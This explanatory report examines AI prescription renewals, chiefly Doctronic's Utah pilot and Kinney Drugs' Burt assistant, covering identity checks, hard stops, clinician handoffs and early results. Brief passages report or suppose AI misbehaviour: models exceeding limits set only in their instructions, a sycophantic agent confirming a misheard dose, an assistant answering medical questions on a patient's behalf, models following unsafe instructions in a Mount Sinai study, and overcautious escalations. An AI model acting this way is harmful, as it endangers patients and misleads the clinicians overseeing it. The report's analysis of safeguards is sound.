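An AI renewal involves two prescribers, the one who first prescribed the medicine and the one whose name goes on the new prescription. Schedule B limits the service to medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed, but it has no separate step to confirm that this provider is still licensed or still treats the patient. A prescription history from the network makes it unlikely that the original prescriber was invented, but it cannot show that they would still agree to the prescription.

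The name on the renewal is harder to interpret. The agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy allows a clinician to take part "solely by being the named prescriber" and have no direct contact with the patient. Nolla Health, which began offering AI prescriptions for acne creams and gels in Utah in October 2026, has a similar arrangement. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that each Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name, though no person writes it.

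A pharmacist who looks up the name will find a real clinician with a valid licence. For most prescriptions, that is good evidence that a clinician judged the drug suitable. Here it is only evidence that a clinician agreed to be named, so the pharmacist cannot tell from the usual licence check who made that judgement.

To address this, the agreement requires Doctronic to identify every AI renewal as such to the pharmacist, but it does not specify where the notice must appear. Doctronic describes the renewal as a standard electronic prescription, the same as one from any licensed provider, and pharmacists can easily overlook a notice in the notes field of such a prescription. A separate, coded field for AI origin would be safer because pharmacy software could then display it prominently and count these prescriptions.

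### How doctors sign for controlled drugs

The federal rules for controlled drugs, such as opioids and stimulants, tie an electronic signature to a doctor much more tightly. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) enforces these rules, which are in Part 1311 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They do not apply to renewals under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, which excludes controlled drugs, but they are a useful model of a strong check on the prescriber.

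Before signing anything electronically, the prescriber has to prove their identity to an approved outside body, or to the hospital's own credentialing office. They then receive the means to sign, which must combine two of the following:

- something they know, such as a password
- something they have, such as a device that is separate from the computer
- something they are, such as a fingerprint

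In a clinic, a prescriber who has these factors still can't sign until two people give them signing access in the software, and at least one of those two must be registered with the DEA. This makes it harder for one dishonest employee to give themselves a doctor's signing access.

An assistant may type in the whole prescription, but only the registered prescriber may sign it. The software shows the prescriber the patient's name, the drug, the strength, the quantity and the directions. The prescriber marks the prescription as ready and then uses both authentication factors, which is the legal signature. The prescriber can sign several prescriptions at once only if they are for the same patient.

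Under the same division of work, an AI agent could prepare the draft, as an assistant does, but could not sign it, because the prescriber must keep sole possession of the device and may not share the password or other factors with anyone. A doctor who stored both factors where an agent could use them would defeat the purpose of the rule, even if every prescription were medically correct.

Two-factor signing proves that the doctor was present and intended to sign, but not that they read the draft carefully, so it offers little protection against automation bias. It would stop prescribers from lending their names to requests they never see. Requiring it for every AI renewal would remove most of the time saved, which is a real drawback for a statin. The case for requiring it is stronger for medicines such as anticoagulants, where a wrong renewal can cause serious bleeding.

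### One record on both sides in England

In England's NHS, by contrast, the patient's request and the doctor's prescription usually begin in the same general practice record. To order repeat medicines in the NHS App, a patient first has to prove their identity, for example with a photo document and a face scan or with registration details from the practice. The patient then chooses from the practice's list of their repeat medicines, and the practice decides whether to issue them.

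The prescriber signs with a smartcard and a passcode. The NHS issues the card only after a local office has checked the holder's identity, and the card is linked to the holder's role. The signed prescription then goes to a central system, from which the pharmacy downloads it. A carer can order on a patient's behalf through proxy access, which the practice has to set up. The carer uses their own log-in, so the record can show who placed the order.

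With this design, there is little need to check whether the patient held the prescription, which Doctronic has to do with photographs and network queries. But the design does nothing to make the list correct. Ann Midson received two anticoagulants at once even though she, the prescriber and the dalteparin prescription were all genuine.

### Checking a caller

Over the telephone, pharmacy staff can't see the caller or check a document. Federal health privacy rules require the pharmacy to verify the identity and authority of anyone it doesn't know before disclosing a patient's information, but largely leave the method to the pharmacy. Staff commonly ask for the patient's name and date of birth. Relatives and anyone who has seen the patient's mail know both, so this check is better at preventing mix-ups between patients than at stopping impostors.

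Calling the prescriber back is a stronger check. In an emergency, a US doctor may order even the most tightly restricted prescribable drugs by telephone. If the pharmacist doesn't know the doctor, federal rules require a reasonable effort to confirm that the call came from a registered prescriber, which may include calling back on the number listed in the telephone directory. Using the directory matters because a number that the caller supplies, or that appears on the pharmacy's display, could belong to an impostor.

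Call-backs matter more now that software can imitate a voice, since a pharmacist can no longer rely on recognising the doctor's voice. They also work when the caller is an AI agent. If an agent rings a pharmacy claiming to represent a clinic, the pharmacist can hang up, call the clinic's published number and ask whether the clinic sent the request. To answer, the clinic needs a log of what its agents have done.

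The pharmacist also needs to know that the caller is an AI. A nurse who says a patient is doing well may have spoken to the patient that morning, whereas an agent may have inferred it from the patient collecting prescriptions regularly. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI, and patients must acknowledge this before using the service. The agreement's requirement to label AI renewals covers pharmacists who receive prescriptions, but not telephone calls between an agent and a pharmacy or clinic.

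### When the pharmacy's AI calls the patient

Kinney Drugs, a pharmacy chain in Vermont and New York, introduced an AI assistant called Burt in May 2026 to handle refills by telephone and text. The patient has to decide whether the caller is genuine, with even less information than a pharmacist would have.

Under Kinney Drugs' *Pharmacy Voice Calls and Text Messaging Communications Terms*, customers agreed to automated calls and texts by giving the pharmacy their telephone number. Anyone who obtained prescription information through Burt promised that they were the patient or had a lawful basis to act for the patient. That promise may matter in a later dispute, but it doesn't prevent an impostor from getting the information, and the terms describe no way of checking whether it is true. They also warn that if a patient gives up a number without telling the pharmacy, its next owner may receive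 messages about the patient's medicines.

Tsehai Alfred interviewed nearly a dozen customers for *Kinney's AI Has Led to Delays, Incorrect Information and Privacy Concerns*, an article on the news site VTDigger. One of them, Kathy Callaghan, said that Burt called almost every day and mumbled the name of a drug. Alfred writes that she approved the refills because she assumed she had run out, and ended up with four bottles of a medicine she takes twice a week. Others reported wrong doses or accounts that the system couldn't find.

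These customers had complaints, so their experiences cannot show how often Burt failed. Callaghan's case is still instructive because most of the identity questions had good answers. Burt reached the right patient, on behalf of her real pharmacy, apparently about drugs she had been prescribed. But Callaghan had never asked for more of them, and agreeing to receive calls is not a request for medicine. She also could not make out the name of the drug she was approving, so her yes was hardly informed permission.

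Kinney Drugs later went back to a keypad system for patients' calls. It kept the AI for refill texts, but patients now have to opt in, VTDigger (2026) reported. Opting in gives the pharmacy the permission for contact that it lacked. Each text would also need to give the drug's name, the date of the last supply and an easy way to say no. Naming the drug can be difficult, because Kinney Drugs lets customers choose to see only part of a drug name in case others read their phone.

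Some of the original terms were sensible. If a customer seemed to want the messages to stop and didn't answer Burt's request for clarification, the pharmacy could treat the silence as withdrawal of consent. This is safer than continuing, because a patient whose messages are stopped by mistake misses a reminder, while an unwanted refill leaves surplus tablets in the house. A parent's access to a child's prescriptions also normally ended when the child turned 18, so nobody had to remember to cancel it.

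### Permission for an agent

The same ideas apply to an AI agent that acts for a patient or a clinic. Sharing a password is a poor way to authorise one, because the agent can do everything the account's owner can, and the record shows only the owner's name. Many US health record systems offer a better method, a standard called SMART on FHIR. The patient logs in on the record system's own page and approves a list of permissions, and the outside app receives a temporary digital key. The system can refuse anything beyond the list, and the patient can withdraw the key without changing a password.

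Such keys usually cover a type of activity, such as reading the patient's medicines. They do not show that the patient wants a particular drug today. Permission for a renewal would have to be narrower. A woman who takes lisinopril could allow an agent to ask a named clinic once, within a week, to renew the 20 mg tablets. If the clinic replied "pending", the agent could not try another doctor, because its permission would cover only one request.

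The limits have to be enforced outside the language model, because a model can misread limits that are only in its instructions and go beyond them. A hard stop, a check that blocks an action regardless of the model's output, would compare each outgoing request with the permission and reject any mismatch.

Under its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic must log every decision point in its AI system and make the log available for review. This helps explain why the AI approved a renewal. To settle a dispute over who asked for the renewal, the log also needs to record who the service verified and how, what permission that person gave, which software sent the request, and which clinician, if any, saw it. Even with those details, a log of Callaghan's calls would show a series of approvals, and a reviewer would have to listen to the recordings to discover that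 she hadn't understood the question.

Neither Part 1311 nor Utah's agreement sets out how to recognise an AI agent that a patient uses. Suppose a patient takes the selfie for Doctronic's identity check, then leaves a general assistant that can operate websites to finish the form. The assistant tells Doctronic's AI that there are no side effects and no new medicines, perhaps because it found no mention of any in the patient's old emails. Doctronic has verified the right person, but that person has not answered any of the medical questions. Doctronic could reduce this risk by showing the patient the answers and asking for a second selfie before it sends the prescription.

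## Which confirmation steps and handoffs stop a wrong order?

A request from the right patient on the right account can still name the wrong medicine or one that a doctor has stopped. Several controls can catch such an error before the patient takes the first tablet. Each control misses some errors, so a safe system needs controls that miss different ones.

In the invented lisinopril request, a hospital stopped a woman's 20 mg tablets because her potassium was high, but her clinic and pharmacy don't know. The same request could go wrong in three other ways. It could name a combination tablet that also contains hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic she has never taken. It could list the 20 mg dose from an old bottle after her doctor has cut the dose to 10 mg. Or it could be for tablets that her clinic renewed yesterday. The table shows which controls could stop each version.

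| Control | Drug already stopped | Combination tablet by mistake | Old, higher dose | Already renewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulary | No | No | No | No |
| Required fields | No | No | No | No |
| Match with last supply | No | Yes | If she has collected the 10 mg tablets | If she has collected the new supply |
| Interaction and allergy software | No | No | No | Only if it also looks for duplicates |
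| Patient's confirmation | If someone asks about stopped medicines | If she knows her usual tablet | If she sees the dose | If she knows of the renewal |
| Clinician's approval | If the clinician reads the discharge summary | If the clinic's list is right | If the clinic's list is right | Yes, at her own clinic |
| Pharmacist verification | If the pharmacist asks her | Yes, from her profile | Yes, from her profile | Yes, at the same pharmacy |

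### A list of permitted medicines

A formulary, the list of medicines a system may handle, is the simplest control, and ordinary software can enforce it. The formulary in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic has about 190 entries and no controlled drugs, so a patient can't get an opioid through the system, whatever reason they give.

The formulary doesn't stop any version of the lisinopril request, because it lists both lisinopril and the combination tablet. Most entries also give only the generic name, the class and one or two diagnoses, without a strength or form. "Metoprolol", for example, covers two salts, one usually taken once a day and the other twice.

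The formulary leaves out some, but not all, of the drugs for which a missing blood test is most dangerous. According to a memorandum by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, it excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and methotrexate and lithium are not on the list. But the list does include metformin, lisinopril and spironolactone, a diuretic that can also raise potassium, even though the same memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and some blood pressure drugs.

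### Complete fields and a match with the last supply

A request should have separate fields for the drug, strength, dose, frequency and quantity, and the software should block it if any field is empty. The software can also check the arithmetic. For example, 30 tablets at one a day should last 30 days. These checks catch omissions and contradictions, but they don't catch a wrong dose entered in the dose field.

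A sample call from Fieldproxy, which sells AI agents, is for a lisinopril refill. The agent asks for the patient's date of birth and the name of the medicine, then says it has sent the request to the doctor. The sample includes no strength, dose or quantity. The software may look these up elsewhere, but a patient who takes a tablet combining lisinopril with another drug could easily call that "lisinopril" too.

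Fixed rules are better than a language model at protecting these fields. Mohsen Bayati helped develop MEDIC, the system that types directions at Amazon Pharmacy. He explains in Stanford Report's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* (2025) that training barely penalises a model for a small error such as changing "weekly" to "daily". A rule that checks the frequency against a medicines database treats that change as a serious mismatch.

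The next step is to compare the request with the last prescription a pharmacy dispensed. Doctronic's Surescripts query, which Schedule B of its agreement requires, would catch the old 20 mg dose if the woman had already collected her 10 mg tablets. If her doctor had told her to take half a 20 mg tablet instead, the pharmacy's history would still match the wrong dose.

A gap between refills can also be a warning sign. Suppose she last collected 30 tablets on 1 March and asks for more on 20 May. Her supply should have run out at the end of March, so she has probably gone about seven weeks without the drug. She may have been missing doses, in which case a renewal could help her, or a doctor may have stopped the drug. August AI's system in Utah screens for such gaps, according to Holland & Knight. The original lisinopril case has no such gap, because the request goes out a week after she leaves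 hospital.

### Interaction and allergy checks

Conventional software can compare the requested drug with the patient's other medicines and recorded allergies. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company runs prescriptions through a database of drug interactions. Such software should flag lisinopril for someone who also takes spironolactone, because the combination can raise potassium to dangerous levels, or for someone with a recorded allergy to enalapril, a drug of the same class.

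The woman in the example takes no interacting drug and has no allergy, so the software finds nothing wrong. "No interactions found" is true of the list it checked, but it is easy to misread as meaning that lisinopril is safe for her. The check would also miss a potassium-based salt substitute from the supermarket unless somebody asked what else she takes.

### Asking the patient

The patient is often the only person who knows what the hospital said. Before it renews anything, Doctronic's AI has to cover eight points under Schedule B:

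- the exact medicine, dose, frequency and route
- the condition it treats
- whether it is working
- side effects
- interactions with other medicines and supplements
- recent medical events, changes in long-term conditions and whether the patient has had the necessary blood tests
- allergies
- symptoms related to the drug or the condition

The question about recent events is the system's best chance to stop the lisinopril renewal, but a lot depends on its wording. A patient who went into hospital with an infection may answer no to "Have there been any changes in your chronic conditions?" because an infection isn't a chronic condition. Two plainer questions would work better: "Have you been in hospital since you last collected these tablets?" and "Has anyone told you to stop taking lisinopril, even for a few days?"

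The patient also needs to know what she is agreeing to. "Lisinopril 20 mg, your blood pressure tablet, one every morning" lets her check the drug, dose, purpose and schedule, while a drug name alone lets her check only the drug. Kinney Drugs' AI gave Kathy Callaghan little more than a mumbled drug name. An open question such as "How do you take this tablet?" is also harder to answer carelessly than a yes-or-no question.

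Patients can also catch errors in their records. Fortune (2025) reports that a healthy man in his twenties received an NHS appointment letter for diabetes, which he didn't have. At a blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, he confirmed that it was wrong, and they found AI-generated summaries in his notes. Comparing two records would not have caught the error if both had contained the same false diagnosis.

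Some patients can't give reliable answers. Doctronic's formulary includes donepezil and memantine, which doctors prescribe for dementia, so the service may be questioning people who can't remember a recent hospital visit. Requiring answers from a carer or sending every request to a clinician would be safer for these drugs.

### Why an instruction to the model is not a hard stop

Telling a language model never to renew lisinopril without a recent potassium result may not reliably prevent such renewals. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* describes a study led by Mount Sinai in New York that gave 20 language models unsafe instructions and had them choose between harmful and safe responses. One instruction was to skip recommended blood tests to reduce workload, according to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*. Brief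 safety reminders cut the share of harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%.

The reminders helped, but roughly one choice in ten was still harmful. In about a fifth of the groups of ten identical runs, the models' choices also fell into more than one category. The tests used multiple-choice cases and openly available models, so the percentages don't predict the error rate of any live service.

A hard stop would instead block the order unless the required potassium result is on file. This works well for conditions that software can test exactly, such as a missing field, a drug outside the formulary or a result older than a set date. No simple rule can decide whether a frail patient still benefits from a statin, so hard stops are a poor fit for clinical judgements of that kind.

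A hard stop can also work as designed and still let the wrong lisinopril request through. If the rule requires a potassium result from the past year, a normal one on file from eight months ago satisfies it, and the order goes through. To stop this order, the rule would have to require a new result after any hospital stay, and the software would need a record of the stay.

### What a clinician needs in a handoff

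If the earlier controls let the request through, a clinician may have to approve it before it goes to the pharmacy. ActiumHealth advertises software that prepares a "ready-to-sign" order that a nurse or doctor only has to click "Approve" to send. This saves time on clerical work such as finding the right pharmacy. But the easier it is to approve an order without opening the record, the more the clinician relies on what the software shows.

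A good handoff tells the clinician what was asked, what was checked, what is unknown, what decision is needed and whom to call. In the original case, the pharmacy's agent described the woman as "stable on lisinopril 20 mg daily for five years". A better message would contain the following:

| Part of the handoff | What the lisinopril message should contain |
|---|---|
| What was asked | Renewal of lisinopril 20 mg, one tablet daily, 30 tablets. The pharmacy's software started this request because no refills remain. The patient has not asked for it. |
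| What was checked | She collected every supply on time. Software found no interaction with other drugs from this pharmacy. |
| What is unknown | Whether she still takes it, whether she has been in hospital, and her latest potassium, kidney function and blood pressure. |
| What decision is needed | Should she still be taking lisinopril? Please check recent test results and hospital letters before answering. |
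| Whom to call | The patient's number, and the name and direct line of the pharmacist on duty. |

The agent could have written this version from the same pharmacy profile, with no new medical information. It separates the agent's findings from its inferences, replacing "stable" with "collected every supply on time". It also lets the one person who can look up the potassium result see that it is missing.

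The list of unknowns has to stay short. If every message warned about every absent test, doctors would soon skip the list, just as they dismiss irrelevant alerts. For lisinopril, a missing potassium or kidney function result belongs on the list, but a missing cholesterol result doesn't.

The doctor's answer also has to reach the pharmacy and the patient, and a missing reply must never count as approval. If the doctor refuses because the hospital stopped the drug, the pharmacy needs that reason in the patient's profile and the patient needs to be told. Otherwise the same software may send the same request next month.

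### Reading back spoken orders

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US safety organisation, and the pharmacists' society ASHP both recommend that anyone taking a medication order by telephone write it down, read it back from what they wrote and wait for the speaker to confirm it. ISMP also advises spelling out drug names that are easy to confuse and saying numbers digit by digit, such as "one five" for 15, so that 15 is not misheard as 50. Both organisations prefer written or electronic orders to spoken ones wherever possible.

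The best-known evidence on read-back comes from laboratory results rather than prescriptions. Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) had laboratory staff ask the people they telephoned to repeat each result, and found errors in 29 of 822 calls (about 3.5%). It seems reasonable to expect similar mishearing with drug names and doses, but there is little direct evidence on how much harm read-back prevents in pharmacies.

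Read-back catches only misheard orders. A pharmacist can correctly repeat "lisinopril, two zero milligrams, once daily" and still dispense a drug that the hospital stopped.

AI agents now make some of these calls. Novoflow sells one that calls pharmacies to resolve discrepancies in dose or quantity, using a script to provide the correct information or clarify what the prescriber intended. An agent can do this safely only if the prescriber has already recorded the answer. If the dose field contains 20 mg and the notes contain 10 mg, the agent cannot determine which dose the prescriber meant and has to ask them.

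An agent could also undermine the read-back. If the pharmacist mistakenly repeats the dose as "40 mg", a language model that tends to agree with people might answer "that's correct". Ordinary software should therefore compare each repeated item with the stored order. When the agent receives an order, it should read back the saved version. If it only repeats the caller's words, the caller may approve them even though the order was saved incorrectly.

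### Why the pharmacist should know that an AI wrote it

The pharmacist is the last professional to see the order before the patient gets the tablets. In the lisinopril examples, the profile would show the combination tablet and the old dose. Pharmacy professor David Nau told Drug Topics that pharmacists can also check vital signs, and that Doctronic's AI can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants lisinopril.

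That blood pressure reading would be useful for most patients, but it could mislead the pharmacist here. The woman has taken no lisinopril since the hospital stopped it, so her blood pressure may well be high. A pharmacist who didn't know about the potassium result could take the reading as a reason to supply the drug. The pharmacist would learn more by asking whether she has been in hospital.

Pharmacists are more likely to ask about a prescription if they know it came from an AI. They learn from the label required by Schedule B that the medical history may consist of the patient's answers to a chatbot, and that they should direct questions to Doctronic's physicians rather than the patient's own clinic.

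The pharmacist needs to know whether a physician reviewed an AI renewal before it was sent, and a label that reads only "AI" omits this. The prescriber's name doesn't show it either because, as Nau points out, the same Doctronic physician is listed both while doctors review each case and later, when the AI decides independently. A short label such as "AI renewal, reviewed by a physician before sending" or "AI renewal, no physician review" would make the difference clear.

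Labels could also do some harm, since pharmacists might delay sound AI renewals out of distrust, or check less carefully because they assume the software has checked everything. Researchers could measure both effects by giving pharmacists identical prescriptions with and without the label.

### After the prescription has gone

The sending software should confirm that the pharmacy received the order and that it matches what the clinician or the AI approved. It should also look for a second active prescription for the same drug. If the woman's clinic renewed lisinopril yesterday and Doctronic renews it today, the pharmacy will probably notice the duplicate if it receives both orders, but the duplicate may be missed if they go to different pharmacies.

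Poor communication between prescribers makes such duplicates more likely. According to Nau, the patient's usual doctor won't know about a Doctronic renewal unless they look for it. That doctor could stop lisinopril in the clinic's record and cancel the clinic's prescription, but leave Doctronic's active. Sending the clinic a copy of every AI renewal would reduce this risk if someone there reads it.

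Cancellation matters most when doctors review prescriptions after the AI has sent them. A reviewer who finds a mistake has to cancel the prescription at the pharmacy, and if the patient has already collected the tablets, someone also has to call the patient. Schedule B sets no deadline for this review. If it happened a month later, a patient with a 90-day supply would already have taken 30 unsafe doses. By contrast, Nolla Health's acne pilot in Utah calls for weekly reviews at the equivalent stage, HealthDay reports, even though acne creams carry far less risk than blood pressure tablets.

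### Utah's approval and escalation rules

Schedule B reduces human review in stages:

| Stage | Review by licensed physicians |
|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| From then on | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. The agreement counts patients, but Medical Economics describes 250 decisions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes 250 requests in each group of medicines. This matters for safety because, if the count covers all drugs together, doctors could spend most of the first stage checking requests for cholesterol and allergy tablets. The AI could then renew anticoagulants on its own after doctors had checked very few of those requests.

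A case can reach a physician at any stage by three routes. A patient can ask for human review, a pharmacist can send any AI renewal to a Doctronic physician, and the AI system must escalate a case automatically if it detects conflicting information, possible complications from the medicine or complexity above a "predetermined" safety threshold. The agreement does not define that threshold, and it sets a physician response time only for urgent cases.

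The three routes complement each other reasonably well, because patients and pharmacists may notice things the AI misses. Automatic escalation is weaker than a hard stop because much of it depends on the AI recognising a problem. Doctronic's AI should escalate the case if the woman mentions her hospital stay. If she leaves it out, nothing in the dispensing record conflicts with her answers, and the AI may renew the lisinopril.

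Doctronic may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, but the patient has to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. Schedule B doesn't specify the limit. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that people who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A firm limit on consecutive renewals would address this concern more directly than better questions, because a patient can answer every question truthfully and still be on a drug that a doctor would now replace.

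### The drug rules proposed in May 2026

After members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards criticised the choice of drugs, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed extra rules in its memorandum of 6 May 2026:

| Medicine | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeats | Remove it from the formulary, along with similar heart rhythm drugs |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding before every renewal. Limit the first supply to 30 days. Require a physician visit at about day 90 with a kidney test, then a review twice a year. Release nothing without current laboratory results |
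| Steroids such as prednisone and methylprednisolone | Never let the AI renew a short course with a falling dose. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a basic blood panel, which includes potassium and kidney function, within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 |

The bleeding questions are a good example of patient confirmation with a clear rule. The AI must ask about unusual bruising, black stools, blood in the urine, coughing up blood and small cuts that won't stop bleeding. It must also ask about signs of bleeding in the brain, newly started painkillers such as ibuprofen or aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. If the patient answers yes to any question, the case goes to a physician, so the model doesn't have to judge how serious a bruise is.

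Flecainide is handled most strictly, which is sensible because it can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms, particularly in people with heart damage, and a chatbot can't take a heart tracing. The steroid rule addresses a different problem. A short course is supposed to end, so a request to renew one may mean that the illness has come back and the patient needs a diagnosis.

The chlorthalidone rule is less clear. "Within 30 days of the first refill" could mean that the blood test must come before the refill or that it can be done up to a month afterward. Only the first reading would let software block an unsafe renewal. The rule also leaves out hydrochlorothiazide, a closely related diuretic that remains on the list and can disturb the body's salts in a similar way. Lisinopril has no special rule, so the wrong renewal in the invented case would pass all of the May proposals.

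It is uncertain how much of this Utah adopted. HealthDay reported in November 2026 that the state had kept the programme but dropped two drugs from the list, without naming them. Flecainide is a likely candidate, since the memorandum proposed removing it. Public accounts don't confirm that Utah adopted any of the proposals requiring Doctronic to ask the bleeding questions, observe the steroid limits or hold blood tests for chlorthalidone.

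### What caution costs

All these controls also delay patients whose requests are sound. In MS NOW's *Letting AI process refills is the wrong solution to a pressing problem*, an emergency doctor describes a woman in her sixties who came to hospital at 11 p.m. because she had run out of blood pressure tablets days earlier. She had taken them successfully for five years but couldn't get an appointment for weeks. She waited four hours for a prescription and paid far more than an ordinary visit would have cost. The doctor opposes AI prescribing, but this case is a strong argument for quick renewals. The patient's dispensing record would look almost the same as that of the woman whose lisinopril the hospital had stopped.

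The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that links missed medicines to about 125,000 US deaths a year. But the legal scholar Sara Gerke and her co-authors point out in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* that faster renewals alone can't help people who miss doses because of side effects or complicated regimens.

Escalations have been common in Utah. In the first five months, Doctronic's AI passed 28% of cases to a physician instead of recommending renewal, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Nonalgorithmic cites company data from January to September in which the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, so most people who tried the service did not get an automated renewal. Some of them may have asked for drugs outside the formulary or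 given up halfway, so the uncompleted requests did not necessarily all raise safety concerns.

The number of people who wait needlessly depends on the escalation rule. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people ask for lisinopril and a doctor has stopped it for ten of them. One rule escalates anyone who reports a hospital stay or an instruction to stop. It flags 60 people, including eight of the ten, so 52 wait needlessly. Another rule escalates anyone without a potassium result from the past three months. It flags 600 people, including nine of the ten, so 591 wait needlessly. The second rule finds one more stopped prescription but needlessly delays 539 more people. It might still be worthwhile because the blood tests would also find high potassium that no doctor knew about.

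The harm from a delay depends on the drug and on how many tablets the patient has left. Missing a statin for a few days rarely matters, but missing apixaban for that long can lead to a stroke. The proposal to release no apixaban without current laboratory results is therefore risky if the software enforces it rigidly. A patient with no signs of bleeding but an overdue kidney test would usually be safer with a short supply and an urgent test than with no anticoagulant.

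Utah already has ways to make escalation less of a burden. Medical Economics reports that Doctronic can offer patients a free video visit if its AI doesn't clear their request. State rules also let a pharmacist supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The patient must be using the medicine at the time, and the pharmacy must have it on file. The pharmacist therefore has to ask the woman whose lisinopril was stopped whether she is still taking it, because the pharmacy's record would suggest that she is.

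## What has Utah's trial of AI prescribing shown?

In Utah's trial so far, doctors have usually agreed when Doctronic's AI recommended renewing a prescription. But they judged each request from information the AI had collected, so their agreement is weak evidence that the renewals were safe. The trial has also produced very little data on whether patients get their medicines sooner or stay healthier.

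### How the Doctronic pilot works

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, which waives specific rules so that companies can test products under supervision. In October 2025, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division agreed to waive the licensing rules for Doctronic's AI prescription renewals for 12 months, provided the company followed the safety plan in Schedule B. The service began in December, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. The state announced it on 6 January 2026.

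The AI is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal and says this fee is temporary and may drop as the service grows. A video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors cost $39 when the company applied to join the sandbox.

The formulary's 192 medicines fall into nine classes, from heart drugs to eye drops. The state says the list excludes controlled drugs, injections such as insulin, and short courses of antibiotics. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the pilot also excludes pain management drugs, but that can't mean all painkillers, because ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib are on the list.

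In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan in 99.2%. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, whereas renewing prescriptions requires noticing when a long-standing treatment should stop. Doctronic's two founders are among the study's authors. Supporters still quote the figures, as in Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026).

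### When doctors stop checking in advance

Physicians review the AI's decisions in three phases. They check every decision in advance in the first phase, every decision afterwards in the second, and a monthly sample in the third. Published accounts differ on whether the first phase covers 250 cases in total or 250 in each class of medicine, because the rule has changed.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the pilot originally needed 250 filled prescriptions in total to move to phase two. Now each medication class has to reach 250 on its own, and the office still has to approve the move. The agreement signed in October 2025 doesn't mention classes, but press reports described the per-class requirement as early as January, so Doctronic may have planned to work that way before the state wrote it into the contract.

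The new rule is safer. The state doesn't confirm that the groups are the nine classes in the formulary, but if they are, the five drugs that reduce clotting now have to qualify separately.

Some of those classes are still very broad. The class for inflammation and pain includes cetirizine, a hay fever tablet; prednisone, a steroid; and hydroxychloroquine, which doctors prescribe for lupus. If the state uses these classes, 250 uneventful renewals of hay fever tablets could end advance review for prednisone.

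### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months, when physicians were still reviewing every case in advance. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and judged 69% of the escalations appropriate. Out of every 100 cases, that works out as follows:

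| What the AI did | What the physician thought | Cases per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Renewal was appropriate | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | More information was needed, such as a laboratory result | 6 |
| Escalated to a physician | Escalation was appropriate | 19 |
| Escalated to a physician | Escalation was too cautious | 9 |

The six cases in the second row matter most for safety. These renewals weren't necessarily wrong, since a blood test might well have come back normal. In phase one, the physician can wait for the result before the patient gets any tablets. In phase two, all six prescriptions would go to the pharmacy before the physician asked for the blood test.

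The nine overcautious escalations delayed patients a little and cost Doctronic some money. The state said it welcomed caution in a new system and wasn't rushing to reduce it. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* add that a company gains nothing by escalating less under these agreements. That seems optimistic, because each escalation uses a doctor's time, which gives the company a financial reason to want fewer.

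The 91% could also include inappropriate renewals, because the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate "based on the AI's gathered information", in TechTarget's words. In the invented lisinopril case, a physician who didn't know about the hospital stay would probably approve the renewal, and it would count towards the 91%.

The agreement rate mainly measures whether the AI reaches the same conclusion as a doctor who has the same facts. An AI that failed this test would be unfit for the job, but the test can't detect errors that occur because both lack a relevant fact. Finding those errors would require comparing a sample of renewals with the patients' full medical records.

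About three months into the pilot, the state reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the company had also analysed the cases in which its AI and its physicians disagreed, and rated them from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale. These ratings are useful, but they came from the company that wants to expand the service. An outside adversarial test found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, although the state concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

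### January to September

More figures came out on 22 October 2026, when the public radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had reported to the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained them. Nonalgorithmic summarises the main results:

- Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September.
- The AI completed fewer than 600 of them.
- Among the renewals that doctors later reviewed, they flagged 13 for safety concerns where both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI.

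The service received about 257 requests a month, far fewer than the company had expected. At launch, its founders said that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in the first year, according to Fortune (2026). With so few requests, rare problems will take much longer to appear than they would have at the usage the company forecast.

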